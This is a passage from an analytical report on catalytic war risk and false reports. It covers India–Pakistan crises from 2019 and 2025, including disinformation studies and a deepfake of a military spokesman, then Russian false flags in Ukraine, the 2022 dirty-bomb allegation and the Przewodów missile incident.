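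Militants stood to gain from a confrontation. In 2002 Pakistan warned Washington that India's mobilisation was drawing Pakistani attention away from Afghanistan, and in 2008 it moved some troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Pakistani officials told India at the time that escalation would serve only the militants. This doesn't prove that the militants planned to provoke a confrontation, but Kashmiri at least would fit Kahn's idea of a catalyst quite well. The aims of the Pahalgam gunmen are much less clear.

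### Control or a shrinking margin

Since 2016 India has gone from raiding just across the Line of Control to bombing one site in undisputed Pakistan and then to striking air bases near Pakistan's capital. These responses came 11, 12 and 15 days after the militant attacks, so India has not become quicker to respond. But the fighting has sped up once it begins, and in 2025 India went from striking militant camps to striking major air bases in three days.

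The scale of India's responses had little to do with the number of people killed. India mobilised a huge force after nine deaths in 2001, launched no strike after about 170 in 2008, and fired cruise missiles after 26 in 2025. Indian policy changed more than the attacks did, so a militant group can now expect a much larger response to a fairly small attack.

One interpretation is that India and Pakistan know how to fight without using nuclear weapons. McClafferty concludes that in 2025 each saw little reason to use them first and thought it could control escalation, and that this confidence encouraged both to take bigger conventional risks. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. Yusuf and Zeb add that nuclear threats have become rarer with each crisis, and that Pakistan would have to take several preparatory steps before it could use its weapons. The 2025 conflict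 killed fewer than 200 people, and Clary thinks both sides calibrated their attacks carefully, even if they sometimes misjudged how the other side would see those attacks.

The economist Jean Drèze takes the opposite view. Drèze (2025), in *Strategic Thinking and the Nuclear Garden Path*, calls it a "dangerous illusion" that India has exposed a Pakistani nuclear bluff and can now strike whenever it likes. He borrows Schelling's image of rocking a boat, which will eventually tip over if people keep doing it. The good record so far does not refute him. Yusuf and Zeb count six militarised crises since 1998. If each had carried a 3% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all six would have been

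0.97^6 ≈ 83%.

Even with a 10% chance each time, it would have been about 53%.

The events of 2025 mostly support Drèze. Each side thought it was responding to the other, and a stray drone may have hit a suspected nuclear site. The officials and experts McClafferty interviewed felt in control, but the interviews don't show that they were. According to Akram, India now keeps some missiles in canisters and has fitted nuclear warheads to missiles on its submarines. He is partisan, but if either country moves towards weapons that are ready to fire, the preparatory steps that reassure Yusuf and Zeb will disappear.

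In late 2026 the Indus treaty was still suspended, and Pakistan had set up a separate force of conventional missiles. India says its 2025 operation is only paused and that it will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war, but it has not applied this policy automatically. In November 2025 a car bomb killed more than a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi, and India did not strike Pakistan, although investigators suspected a cell linked to Jaish-e-Mohammed. The next day a suicide bomber killed 12 people in Islamabad. Pakistan's prime minister blamed militants backed by India, which India denied. Pakistan did not attack India, but Yusuf and Zeb warn that after some future bombing Pakistan's leaders may feel they have to.

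## False reports during the India–Pakistan fighting of 2019 and 2025

People in India and Pakistan often received false reports about the air strikes of 2019 and 2025. In 2019 the most important false claims probably came from the two governments. In 2025 television channels, influencers and anonymous accounts added many more, some made with AI. Researchers have counted posts, views and corrections, mostly for 2025. None has shown that a false report changed a military decision in either crisis, though outsiders can't see the records that might settle the question.

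### Balakot from above

India and Pakistan disagreed about where India's bombs fell on 26 February 2019. According to the timeline in *A Computational Analysis of Polarization on Indian and Pakistani Social Media* (Tyagi, Field and colleagues, 2020), Indian officials said the bombs had hit a militant camp 70 kilometres beyond the Line of Control and killed over 200 terrorists. Pakistani officials said they had landed in an empty area five or six kilometres beyond the line.

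Commercial satellites let outsiders check these claims within days. DFRLab's *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* compared images from 25 and 27 February and found new marks only in woodland, with no visible damage to the buildings nearby. In an analysis carried by The Wire, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute also found no damage in an image from 27 February. The Quint reported that the institute then obtained a sharper image from the same day, which showed intact roofs. European Space Imaging, which supplied the sharper image, also saw no damage, according to its *PAKISTAN* (2019). Dawn's *Images show Balakot buildings intact at scene of Indian attack* (2019) reported that Reuters found at least six buildings still standing on 4 March.

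India replied that the bombs had gone through the roofs and exploded inside. Newslaundry's *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment* (2019) notes that some analysts found marks on the roofs consistent with this, and that the Indian air force gave the government a dossier of twelve images. Pakistan waited more than a month before taking eight journalists to the site, and even then tarpaulins covered some areas. It is still hard to believe that hundreds of people died in buildings that looked intact the next day, although the delay looks suspicious and a satellite could miss a small hole.

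Both sides also made doubtful claims about the air battle on 27 February. Pakistan first said it had captured two Indian pilots, then corrected this to one. India said the fighter it lost had shot down a Pakistani F-16, but *Foreign Policy* magazine reported in April that American officials had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. India did not admit until October that its own missile had brought down an Indian helicopter that day, killing seven people.

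Ordinary users added cruder material. Fact-checkers found that a video said to show the air strike came from Arma 2, a military video game, and that photographs said to show dead militants came from the 2005 Kashmir earthquake. Old pictures of crashed Indian aircraft circulated in Pakistan as proof of new victories.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the online material in 2019 was false. Tyagi and colleagues collected 2.5 million tweets from 567,000 users, but they measured opinion. They chose a few hashtags with an obvious position, such as one demanding revenge, and scored other hashtags by how often they appeared in the same tweets as these. About 14% of users favoured aggression, and their side accounted for 25% of the tweets. Politicians from India's ruling party, the BJP, called for escalation more than politicians from other parties did. The exact percentages are uncertain,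 because the scores for aggression and peace matched human judgments only 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026), in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, list three other studies of posts from the 2019 crisis, on topics such as national loyalty and messages of hope.

### The attack on Karachi that never happened

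The best-known false report of 2025 was that the Indian navy had attacked Karachi, Pakistan's busiest port. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the story from WhatsApp to television. One message placed the aircraft carrier INS Vikrant at the inland city of Lahore. Another soon said the ship was at Karachi and had destroyed the port, and television news carried the claim within minutes.

Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan* describes how, just before midnight on 8 May, a journalist at a Hindi-language network messaged colleagues that the navy might attack soon. Another replied only "Karachi", and minutes later the channel reported a strike.

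*Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research group, found at least ten Indian channels that reported the attack. The next day, a post on the port's official X account said the port had "sustained heavy damage". The port blamed hackers for the post. A journalist who checked the port's account, apparently the best possible source, would have found the story confirmed.

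Global Voices (2025) recorded other reports that Pakistan's army chief had been arrested, that India had captured Islamabad and that separatists controlled the city of Quetta. Some of this was deliberate. *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that an Indian security official anonymously told The Washington Post that spreading misinformation was a tactic of war. One partisan account on X told its more than 400,000 followers to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, even if it was false. Article 14, an Indian news site, reported that another account had praised people who did so as an "electronic warfare arm of the motherland".

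Pakistan's government posted a montage containing a clip from the game Arma 3. Pakistani users falsely said that an Indian unit had raised a white flag and that Pakistan had captured a female Indian pilot. In the Stimson Center account, Christopher Clary judges that Pakistan's government made more claims it could not support than India's did. For example, it said that Indian missiles aimed at Pakistan had fallen short near Amritsar, the holiest city of India's Sikhs, and Clary thinks this claim was fictitious. Social media users used similar claims to turn Sikhs against the Indian government.

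Some false pictures accompanied true claims, which makes the falsehoods harder to count. Pakistani accounts shared old photographs of other crashed aircraft as evidence that India had just lost a Rafale, a French-built fighter. A Washington Post investigation did find Rafale wreckage in India.

### The spokesman's invented confession

On 8 May a video appeared in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, seemed to tell a press conference that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighters. Somebody had altered footage from 2024 to change his words. Alt News, another Indian fact-checker, found that several news outlets had published the video and then deleted their reports. The video also reached mainstream television debates, according to RNZ (2025).

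By the next afternoon, Hany Farid, a forensic specialist at Berkeley, had confirmed that the video was a deepfake, meaning it had been altered with AI. Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, pointed out that the lips did not match the voice. In Pakistan, Soch Fact Check (2025) found no record of any such admission, and its audio software classified the voice as fake. Detection software was less reliable on its own. NewsMeter's *Fact Check* reports that only five of seven audio classifiers rated the voice as synthetic with high confidence. The old press conference was stronger evidence because it showed where the pictures had come from.

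The video was convincing but poorly suited to starting or widening a war. Pakistan's leaders knew what their spokesman had said and how many aircraft they had lost. An Indian commander who believed the video would have thought India was winning. Soch Fact Check later examined a similar video in which India's army chief seemed to admit losing six jets and 250 soldiers.

A false threat would be more dangerous. An altered video that circulated a week before India's strikes showed Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" if it attacked India. It was corrected in less than a day, probably because Trump is so well known.

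### What researchers counted

The most cited study is Khan, Raj and Khan's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a Washington research group. They collected 1,200 posts from several platforms and examined 437 on X in detail. Of those 437 posts, 179 (41%) came from verified accounts and only 73 (about 17%) carried a Community Note, a short correction that X users write and vote on.

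The researchers found posts by searching for words and hashtags related to claims that fact-checkers had already investigated, so these percentages do not show what share of all posts about the conflict was false. This method may also have exaggerated how often false posts got a correction, since a note is easier to write when a fact-check already exists.

ISD searched X for false claims from 6 to 11 May and recorded how many people saw the most popular versions. The first row below comes from the CSOH study and the others from ISD.

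| Post on X | Views | Community Note |
|---|---|---|
| AI image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi | 9.6 million | None |
| Plane crash in Philadelphia, shown as Karachi port | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Pakistani government montage with a video game clip | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
| Claim that the whole of Karachi port was "in ashes" | 2 million | None |
| Altered video of Pakistan's spokesman, most popular copy | 824,800 | None |
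| Altered video of Trump | 793,300 | Within 24 hours |

A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so these figures do not show how many people believed it. The notes also depended heavily on the evidence attached to a claim. The Philadelphia video got a note quickly because anyone could find the original, while the claim that the port was in ashes came with no picture to trace.

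In August 2026, the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, published a longer study, *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It examined about 1,100 posts containing false claims, hate speech or AI-made content, most of them from Indian accounts. Every post the researchers had documented on X in April and May 2025 was still there, whereas TikTok had removed most of its videos and Meta a large share of its posts. YouTube and Facebook had left up false reports by established Indian news channels. CSOH supplied the study's Indian data, so the study does not independently confirm the CSOH figures, and this may also have affected the balance of posts between the two countries. The researchers could not read messages in private WhatsApp groups, where the Karachi story seems to have started.

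### Fact-checkers and censors

The Indian government's fact-checking unit refuted more than 60 claims, many of them about Pakistani victories, according to Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war*. The government also ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts and banned over a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels, including news outlets. Pakistan lifted its long-standing ban on X, a move that Pakistani media described as a way of countering India's version of events.

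A government at war is a poor judge of which reports are false. China's state newspaper *China Daily* reported on 7 May that at least three Indian jets had crashed, and the Indian unit dismissed this as propaganda. India had lost several aircraft but did not admit it until the end of the month. The independent fact-checkers were more even-handed, and Indian sites exposed much of the false reporting on Indian television. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* quotes a group of women journalists who complained that several outlets had ignored even the government's own clarifications.

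### Did a false report change a decision?

False reports affected the public. Ruhee Neog, who directs a security institute in Delhi, describes messages in Jammu urging people to hoard food and fuel, though neither was running short (Neog, in *A Live-Streamed Crisis*). The false footage of Karachi frightened people there and in Peshawar, according to South Asian Voices. According to a report carried by the American radio station WEMU (2025), shelling killed Mohammad Iqbal, a seminary teacher in Indian Kashmir, while he was trying to evacuate students. A guest on Indian television then said he had radicalised others.

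The effect on the media is also clear, since channels broadcast claims from WhatsApp and then supplied partisans with respectable-looking clips to share.

There is less evidence about how false reports affected leaders. Joyojeet Pal, who studies social media at the University of Michigan, warned that online anger can force governments to do things they would rather not do, as Noor Hindi (2025) reported. CSOH likewise says that disinformation pressed decision-makers into more rigid positions, but its data consist of posts, which cannot show how decision-makers responded. After India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the ceasefire, nationalists abused him so heavily online that he locked his X account. But the ceasefire held, and nobody has shown that the abuse changed Indian policy.

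Some leaders did repeat false material. An Indian minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared a report that illustrated the attack on Karachi with a picture of a 2023 naval exercise. In the Senate after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted an invented British newspaper headline praising his country's air force. Both men repeated good news about their own side, and no military action is known to have followed.

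General Anil Chauhan, India's defence chief, said that countering false stories took up about 15% of the armed forces' time (Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor*). He mostly blamed Pakistan, though a commentary in The Wire noted that many of the culprits were Indian. Chauhan did not explain how he arrived at his estimate. If it is roughly right, false reports distracted the armed forces during a fast-moving fight, which could have caused a mistake. But he did not name any decision made because of a false report.

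The false report of an Indian naval attack on Karachi is the best test of whether such reports provoke retaliation, because a real attack on Pakistan's main port would have been a huge escalation. Pakistan did not retaliate, presumably because a phone call to Karachi was enough to find out that nothing had happened. Pakistan's large attacks on 10 May 2025 followed real strikes on its air bases. Pakistan's official denial that it had sent drones into India was probably the false statement that raised tension most.

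According to The Tribune (2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that AI-generated disinformation put the two countries at risk of a longer confrontation and even a nuclear clash. This is a reasonable warning about what might happen, but the known record of May 2025 contains no decision that disinformation pushed toward either outcome. Nor has anyone publicly traced India's fear of a Pakistani nuclear strike in 2019 to a fabricated report.

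The false reports seem to have had large effects on the public and the media, possibly influenced leaders, and wasted commanders' time. The lack of evidence for anything worse is only moderately reassuring, because a minister who had acted on a fake would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Victories that let both sides stop

Some false reports may even have made it easier to stop fighting. McClafferty draws on earlier work that found crises between India and Pakistan end partly because each government trusts the other not to force it into a "humiliating defeat". If so, a false report of victory can help, because a government that appears to have won can accept a ceasefire more easily.

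This fits 2019 quite well. Indians heard that their air force had killed hundreds of militants, while Pakistanis heard that it had bombed some trees. Pakistan still retaliated the next day, but officials on both sides then played down the damage, and India could claim a success when the fighting stopped. In 2025 both governments declared victory after the ceasefire, and Pakistan now celebrates its own every year on 16 May. India's blocking orders may have helped a little, because fewer people saw the other side's version.

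But an invented victory can also make a ceasefire look like a betrayal. A viewer who believed Karachi was burning and Islamabad had fallen might well ask why India stopped. False victories are also likely to make the next crisis worse, because if both publics think they won easily, they will expect their governments to go further.

An invented enemy attack does not have this calming effect. During the 2025 fighting, Indian channels reported that terrorists from Pakistan had carried out a suicide bombing in Rajouri, near the Line of Control. Indian authorities never confirmed the report. A catalyst would want stories like this one because they give a government a reason to retaliate.

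### How much an outsider could add

Most of the false material came from partisans of the two sides, so a catalyst would have had to compete with them for attention. If an outsider had added 10,000 tweets to the 2.5 million that Tyagi and colleagues collected in 2019, the additions would have been about 0.4% of the total. Recorded Future's *Influence Operations and Conflict Escalation in South Asia* describes two covert networks active in 2025, one supporting India with more than 900 fake accounts and one supporting Pakistan with more than 300. Hardly any real users engaged with either network, although the pro-India one was blaming Pakistan within two hours of the Pahalgam attack. The researchers could not establish whether the governments controlled the networks.

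Looking like an outsider is also a disadvantage. Khare and colleagues studied 305,000 Reddit comments from six India–Pakistan crises and found that communities gave lower scores to people who usually posted on the other side's forums, whether they were polite or hostile. A catalyst would therefore do better to pose as a local patriot.

The clearest foreign involvement in 2025 came from China, which aimed to sell aircraft. China spread mislabelled photographs and video game clips to make the Rafale look worse than its own J-10, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025). The commission had first accused China of using fake accounts and AI images, and newspapers widely repeated that claim before the commission corrected it.

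But the partisans also make an outsider's work easier. An outsider's false post is hard to pick out among thousands of others, and partisans spread anything that suits them without asking where it came from. Nobody has publicly identified who wrote the WhatsApp message about Karachi or who took over the port's account. Either could have been an Indian patriot, a bored teenager or someone in a third country. An outsider who wanted to influence the fighting would probably gain little from posting in bulk, and more from getting one false report of an attack into a channel officials trust, at an hour when they could not easily check it.

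## Forecast false flags and a stray missile: the war in Ukraine

Fact-checkers in India and Pakistan could correct a false report only once it was circulating. In early 2022, when Russia had massed troops around Ukraine, the American and British governments tried to expose provocations before they happened. They announced that Russia was planning to stage incidents and blame the Ukrainians. Deliberately publishing secret intelligence in this way is called strategic declassification. Two further tests came during the war, when Russia accused Ukraine of building a radioactive bomb and when a missile killed two people inside NATO territory.

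### Warnings without evidence

In January American officials said that Russia had already sent operatives to carry out a false-flag attack in eastern Ukraine. On 22 January the UK government's press release *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (2022) identified a former Ukrainian member of parliament, Yevhen Murayev, as a possible leader for the country after an invasion, and listed four other politicians with links to Russian intelligence. According to DW, the Foreign Office declined to provide evidence. *The information war over Ukraine* (Allsop, 2022) found that some American news stories repeated the claim more or less uncritically. Others pointed out the lack of evidence, but none that Allsop saw stressed that the British government was facing a scandal over parties during the pandemic, which gave it a reason to want the news to focus on something else.

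The most detailed warning came on 3 February from Ned Price, the U.S. State Department's spokesman. He said Russia was considering a propaganda video of a fake Ukrainian attack, with staged explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners. The video was one of several options, and Price did not claim that anyone had made it yet. He explained in the *State Department Press Briefing* (2022) that publicity might persuade Russia to drop the plan and, if it didn't, would help people recognize the video as fake when it appeared.

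Price released no document, intercept or picture. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press (AP) asked where the declassified information was, Price answered, "I just delivered it." Lee said he remembered the claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and the assurances that Kabul would not fall. Price replied that the government had to protect its sources and methods, and that if Russia did not go ahead, this would not show it had never planned to. "But then it's unprovable," Lee said. Britain's foreign secretary, Liz Truss, nevertheless called the announcement "clear and shocking evidence" of Russian aggression, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022).

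Lee had found a real weakness, because a warning that prevents a plot also removes the best proof that the plot existed. Two weeks later Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council to expect a sequence of events that would be easier to check, according to Rev's transcript, *Sec of State Antony Blinken Addresses Russia-Ukraine Crisis UN Speech Transcript* (2022). Russia would invent a pretext, perhaps a terrorist bombing, a mass grave, a drone strike on civilians or a chemical attack. Its leaders would then "theatrically convene emergency meetings", and the invasion would follow. Blinken acknowledged that American intelligence had been wrong before, but said that anyone could now see more than 150,000 Russian troops around Ukraine.

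A published forecast can change how people judge a later incident. Suppose an explosion kills civilians in eastern Ukraine, Russia blames the Ukrainians, and a foreign diplomat thinks there is a 50% chance that they did it. The Americans had forecast that Russia would stage something similar. If Russia did stage it, suppose there was a 60% chance that the Americans would find out and say so in advance. If Ukraine did it, there was only a 10% chance that they would have issued such a forecast by mistake. The chance that Ukraine was responsible then falls to

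(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

But a diplomat who remembers Iraq might suspect the Americans of inventing a forecast to cover for a real Ukrainian attack. If they would do that half the time, the chance that Ukraine was responsible falls only to about 45%. The warning is then almost useless, and the Americans could not easily make it more credible without revealing how they knew.

### Testing the videos from Donbas

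Open-source investigators had the opposite problem. They check claims against public material such as videos, satellite images and file metadata, as outsiders did with the Indian air strike at Balakot. They can publish all their evidence, so nobody has to trust them, but they can't start until a fake appears.

In February 2022, the Russian media and the Russian-backed separatists who held part of Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, produced a series of supposed Ukrainian attacks. Bellingcat (2022), an investigative group that works mainly from online material, kept a spreadsheet of the incidents.

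File dates exposed some of the videos. Phones and cameras embed data in a recording, including the time and sometimes the location. Most social media platforms delete these data, but Telegram, which the separatists used, sometimes doesn't. On 18 February the leaders of the two separatist republics, Donetsk and Luhansk, published video statements announcing an emergency evacuation of civilians to Russia, which they blamed on Ukrainian aggression. Waters, a Bellingcat investigator, explains in *Belling the cat. Metadata and manipulation* that the files dated from 16 February, when the fighting had barely begun to increase. The Donetsk leader, Denis Pushilin, even said in his video that it was the 18th. A camera set to the wrong date might explain one mismatch, but probably not two from separate republics.

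The same day, the Donetsk separatists released what they called body-camera footage of Polish-speaking saboteurs trying to blow up a tank of chlorine at a sewage works. The file was dated 8 February, and investigators recognised the explosions on the soundtrack from an online video of a Finnish military exercise. According to the Taipei Times (2022), the Finnish recording dated from April 2010, and the makers of the fake had edited out some excited "ooohs" from the recruits. Ukrainian intelligence, which was not a neutral source, blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The evidence that the video was faked is very strong, because a wrong clock could explain the file's date but not the Finnish explosions.

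The American warnings do not seem to have deterred the video's makers. If the file date is right, somebody filmed the chlorine attack five days after Price publicly warned of a fake video. The separatists released it the day after Blinken told the Security Council to expect a faked chemical attack.

Investigators also checked where videos were filmed by comparing the roads, buildings and trees in them with satellite and street-level images until they found the one place that matched, a method called geolocation. On 21 February Russia said that Ukrainian armoured vehicles had crossed its border and that its forces had destroyed them. Investigators found that the footage was filmed well inside separatist territory, in the same place as a video of a border post that Ukraine had supposedly shelled. Sam Cranny-Evans, an analyst at the London defence institute RUSI, told the BBC's *Ukraine crisis*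 that there was "no compelling evidence" that the burned vehicle was Ukrainian, and it looked like a version built in Russia.

The nastiest video appeared on 22 February. It showed three burnt bodies in a car that a Ukrainian roadside bomb had supposedly hit. One skull had straight cuts of the kind a pathologist makes during an autopsy. Bellingcat consulted an explosives expert and forensic pathologists. Its report, *‘Exploiting Cadavers’ and ‘Faked IEDs’*, concluded that the injuries did not fit a bomb, and that the victims had probably undergone autopsies before somebody burned their bodies in the car. This video came closest to the one Price had described, because it used real corpses. But Price had expected Russian intelligence to make the film, and Waters attributes it to the separatists.

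A later fake shows how quickly investigators can work. On 27 March 2023 pro-Russian channels spread dashcam footage of two supposed Ukrainian soldiers abusing a Russian-speaking woman and firing a shot. Bellingcat's *How Online Investigators Proved Video of Ukrainian Soldiers Harassing Woman was Staged* (2023) traced the first post to 12:31 Central European Time. By that evening a volunteer group, GeoConfirmed, had placed the scene at a crossroads near the city of Donetsk, about 30 kilometres behind the front line, in an area that Russian forces had held since 2014. A man living nearby photographed tree branches there that matched those in the video. The Russian foreign ministry deleted its post without comment, and a prominent pro-Russian military blogger admitted that the video was fake. By then the video had millions of views, and the Russian embassy in London left its copy online.

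### What exposure achieved

On 21 February 2022, President Putin held a televised meeting of his security council, much as Blinken had predicted. The meeting supposedly took place at five in the afternoon, but some participants' watches showed about noon. Putin then recognised the two separatist republics as independent states. Russia invaded on 24 February, so publicity had failed in its first aim of preventing an invasion.

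Releasing the intelligence may have done better in its second aim, denying Russia a believable excuse. Waters thinks Russia's justification failed to convince people, and that its story about neo-Nazis in Ukraine was relatively unsuccessful "at least in Europe and North America". That seems right, but it is hard to tell how much the releases contributed. The videos were clumsy enough that investigators would probably have exposed them anyway. The troops were visible on commercial satellite images, and few people in the West would have accepted an attack on Kyiv as a proportionate response to a roadside bomb in Donbas.

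The false stories may have been meant for Russians rather than Western governments. The Moscow Times' *Information War Rages Ahead of Feared Russian Invasion* (2022) reported that Sergiy Kvit, a former Ukrainian education minister, thought most of them were. If so, investigators posting in English had little chance of reaching the people the videos were meant to persuade.

These staged incidents were Russia's own false flags, so corrections had as little effect on Moscow as they had on Qatar's neighbours. Exposure should work better against a catalyst that is deceiving both sides. But American intelligence was already watching Russia closely and could see the invasion force gathering, whereas a small group planning a provocation might attract no attention until it acted.

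### The dirty bomb that inspectors could not find

In October 2022 Russia made its own forecast. Its army was retreating, and Ukrainian advances threatened to trap about 25,000 Russian soldiers on the west bank of the Dnipro, near Kherson. On 23 October the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts. RFE/RL's *Russian Defense Minister Shoigu Holds Calls With U.S., Other NATO Counterparts* reports that, according to his ministry, he raised the danger of a Ukrainian provocation with a "dirty bomb" in three of the four calls. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion. The ministry gave no evidence. The state news agency RIA Novosti went further, claiming that Ukraine might set off a small nuclear weapon on its own territory and blame Russia.

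The United States, Britain and France rejected the allegation the same day and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation. Five days later Dmitry Polyansky, a Russian diplomat at the United Nations, said that Ukraine wanted to bring the West directly into the war. Russia was accusing Ukraine of plotting something very like a catalytic war between Russia and NATO, while NATO governments suspected Russia of preparing a false flag. A state planning a false flag has good reason to issue the same warning as a state that sincerely fears one.

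The call to the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, was probably the most important. The Institute for the Study of War (2022), a Washington research group, noted that Russia's summary did not mention a dirty bomb. But according to the journalist Bob Woodward's book, which TASS summarised, Shoigu did raise it, and Austin said the Americans did not believe him. The two men had also had a tense conversation two days earlier. Woodward writes that Austin said the Americans knew Russia was considering tactical nuclear weapons, and that using even one would change the world (ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*). Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, called the dirty-bomb episode "probably the most hair-raising moment of the whole war".

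The public evidence for the allegation was poor. The Russian foreign ministry illustrated it with a photograph that the Slovenian government's *Radioactive waste in Slovenia is stored safely* (2022) identified as a picture of smoke detectors from 2010. The head of Russia's radiation defence troops, Igor Kirillov, argued that the West would mistake a dirty bomb for a low-yield nuclear weapon. The Moscow Times' *After Mobilization the Kremlin Is Turning to Dirty Bomb Diplomacy* (2022) objected that the two are easy to tell apart. If a dirty bomb went off, sensors would not detect the light and blast of a nuclear explosion, and nuclear forensics would find no fresh fission products.

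In response, Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. They visited the three places Russia had named: a research institute in Kyiv, a uranium-processing plant and a rocket factory in Dnipro. According to the IAEA (2022), the inspectors had unrestricted access and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. They also took environmental samples for later analysis. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022) reported that the agency adopted a resolution welcoming this assessment on 17 November.

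Opening the sites to inspectors was more persuasive than a denial alone. Russia could not easily dismiss the result, because Putin had called for inspections on 27 October, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity at facilities*. But three inspections could not prove that Ukraine had no dirty bomb anywhere, since someone could assemble a crude one in a garage with only explosives and a strong radioactive source, such as those that hospitals and factories use. The inspectors could test the allegation only because Russia had named particular places.

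*Six Days in October*, a chronology of the episode by the Washington research institute CSIS, dates Russia's last explicit warning to 28 October, before the IAEA had reported, so the inspections do not explain why the scare ended. By then Shoigu had also called the Indian and Chinese defence ministers, and the Indian minister had told him that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. American officials later said that pressure from India and China helped deter Putin from using a nuclear weapon. They may be right, but only if he was seriously considering it.

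CSIS offers five possible reasons for the allegation: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, a sincere belief, an attempt to frighten the Russian public, and a distraction. It finds the veiled threat less convincing, since Russia made no clear demand and American officials saw no unusual movement of its nuclear forces. Preparation for nuclear use and sincere belief both fit much of the evidence, but they call for opposite responses. A government preparing to use a nuclear weapon might back down if the Americans put their own forces on alert, while one that feared a plot would see the alert as confirmation of it.

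When asked on 25 October about a possible false flag, President Biden said, "I don't know." The United States relied almost entirely on public statements and private diplomacy, and so avoided giving a frightened Russian government anything new to misread.

### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's last dirty-bomb warning, a missile came down in Przewodów, a Polish farming village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. It landed at 15:40, during a heavy Russian missile attack on Ukraine, and NATO governments had to judge what had happened. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and three of them have nuclear weapons.

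The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland* describes an alert that AP sent shortly before 2 p.m., presumably Washington time (about 8 p.m. in Poland). It quoted a senior American intelligence official as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. Poland's foreign ministry was more careful. In a statement quoted in Meduza's *A high probability that this was a Ukrainian air defenses* (2022), it called the missile "Russian-made" and summoned the Russian ambassador to explain. That description was accurate enough, but as with stolen plutonium, knowing the origin could lead people to blame the wrong state, because Ukraine also used missiles it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

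Russia denied responsibility, and this time it was probably telling the truth. But after three weeks of arguing about the dirty bomb, few people in NATO were inclined to believe it.

Western leaders corrected the story in stages. Overnight, Polish time, Biden said it was unlikely that the missile had been fired from Russia (DW's *Biden says 'unlikely' missile fired from Russia* (2022)). The next day, Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, said it was "very likely" a Ukrainian air-defence missile. He spoke less than 23 hours after the explosion, as ANSA's *Polish president, 'very likely' missile from Ukraine defence* (2022) carried his statement at 14:24. NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, gave the same preliminary finding that day. According to DW, he added that Russia bore ultimate responsibility because Ukraine had been defending itself against a Russian attack.

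Duda based his conclusion partly on the crash site. TVN24's *Polish president Duda says the missile blast wasn't an attack on Poland* reports him as saying that the missile was probably a Soviet model from the 1970s. Investigators had found signs of a heavy object falling, perhaps with leftover fuel exploding, but not of an ordinary warhead going off. This evidence fits an air-defence missile that missed its target better than a cruise missile aimed at a village. The timing also fits, since Ukraine was firing many air-defence missiles at that moment.

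Ukraine did not accept this at first. President Zelensky had blamed Russia on the evening of the explosion, and after Duda spoke he still said he had no doubt that the missile was not Ukrainian. Kyiv asked to see the site and its partners' data (DW's *Ukraine updates*). Zelensky may have believed what his commanders told him. But Ukraine would have gained a great deal if NATO had entered the war, so its allies had a reason to check its account for themselves. There is no evidence that Ukraine fired at Poland deliberately. If the finding is right, Ukraine was an accidental third party, and for some hours many people blamed Russia for a Ukrainian missile.

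The alliance had time to wait for the evidence. The explosion had destroyed no military forces, and nobody thought that a larger attack on Poland was minutes away. Poland considered asking for formal consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which do not commit any member to fight. NATO governments also had their own information about the missile, so they did not have to rely on a news agency.

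AP relied on a single anonymous official for its false report of a Russian attack on NATO. Its published *Correction* says that the missiles were Russian-made and most likely fired by Ukraine in defence against a Russian attack. According to Polskie Radio, AP dismissed one of its reporters, James LaPorta, over what it called an "egregious mistake" and began reviewing its rules on anonymous sources. Nobody has shown that the official meant to mislead anyone, but a single conversation with a journalist was enough to spread the false report around the world.

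## What the cases share, and why retaliation stayed conventional

For some hours after the missile hit Przewodów, many people blamed the wrong state, but NATO did not retaliate. Most of the other cases also ended at the second of the four steps or earlier, and none reached the fourth.

| Case | Provocation | Wrong state blamed | Retaliation | Nuclear use | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
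| Soviet proposal, 1970 | Feared, but none came | No | No | No | Nothing to stop |
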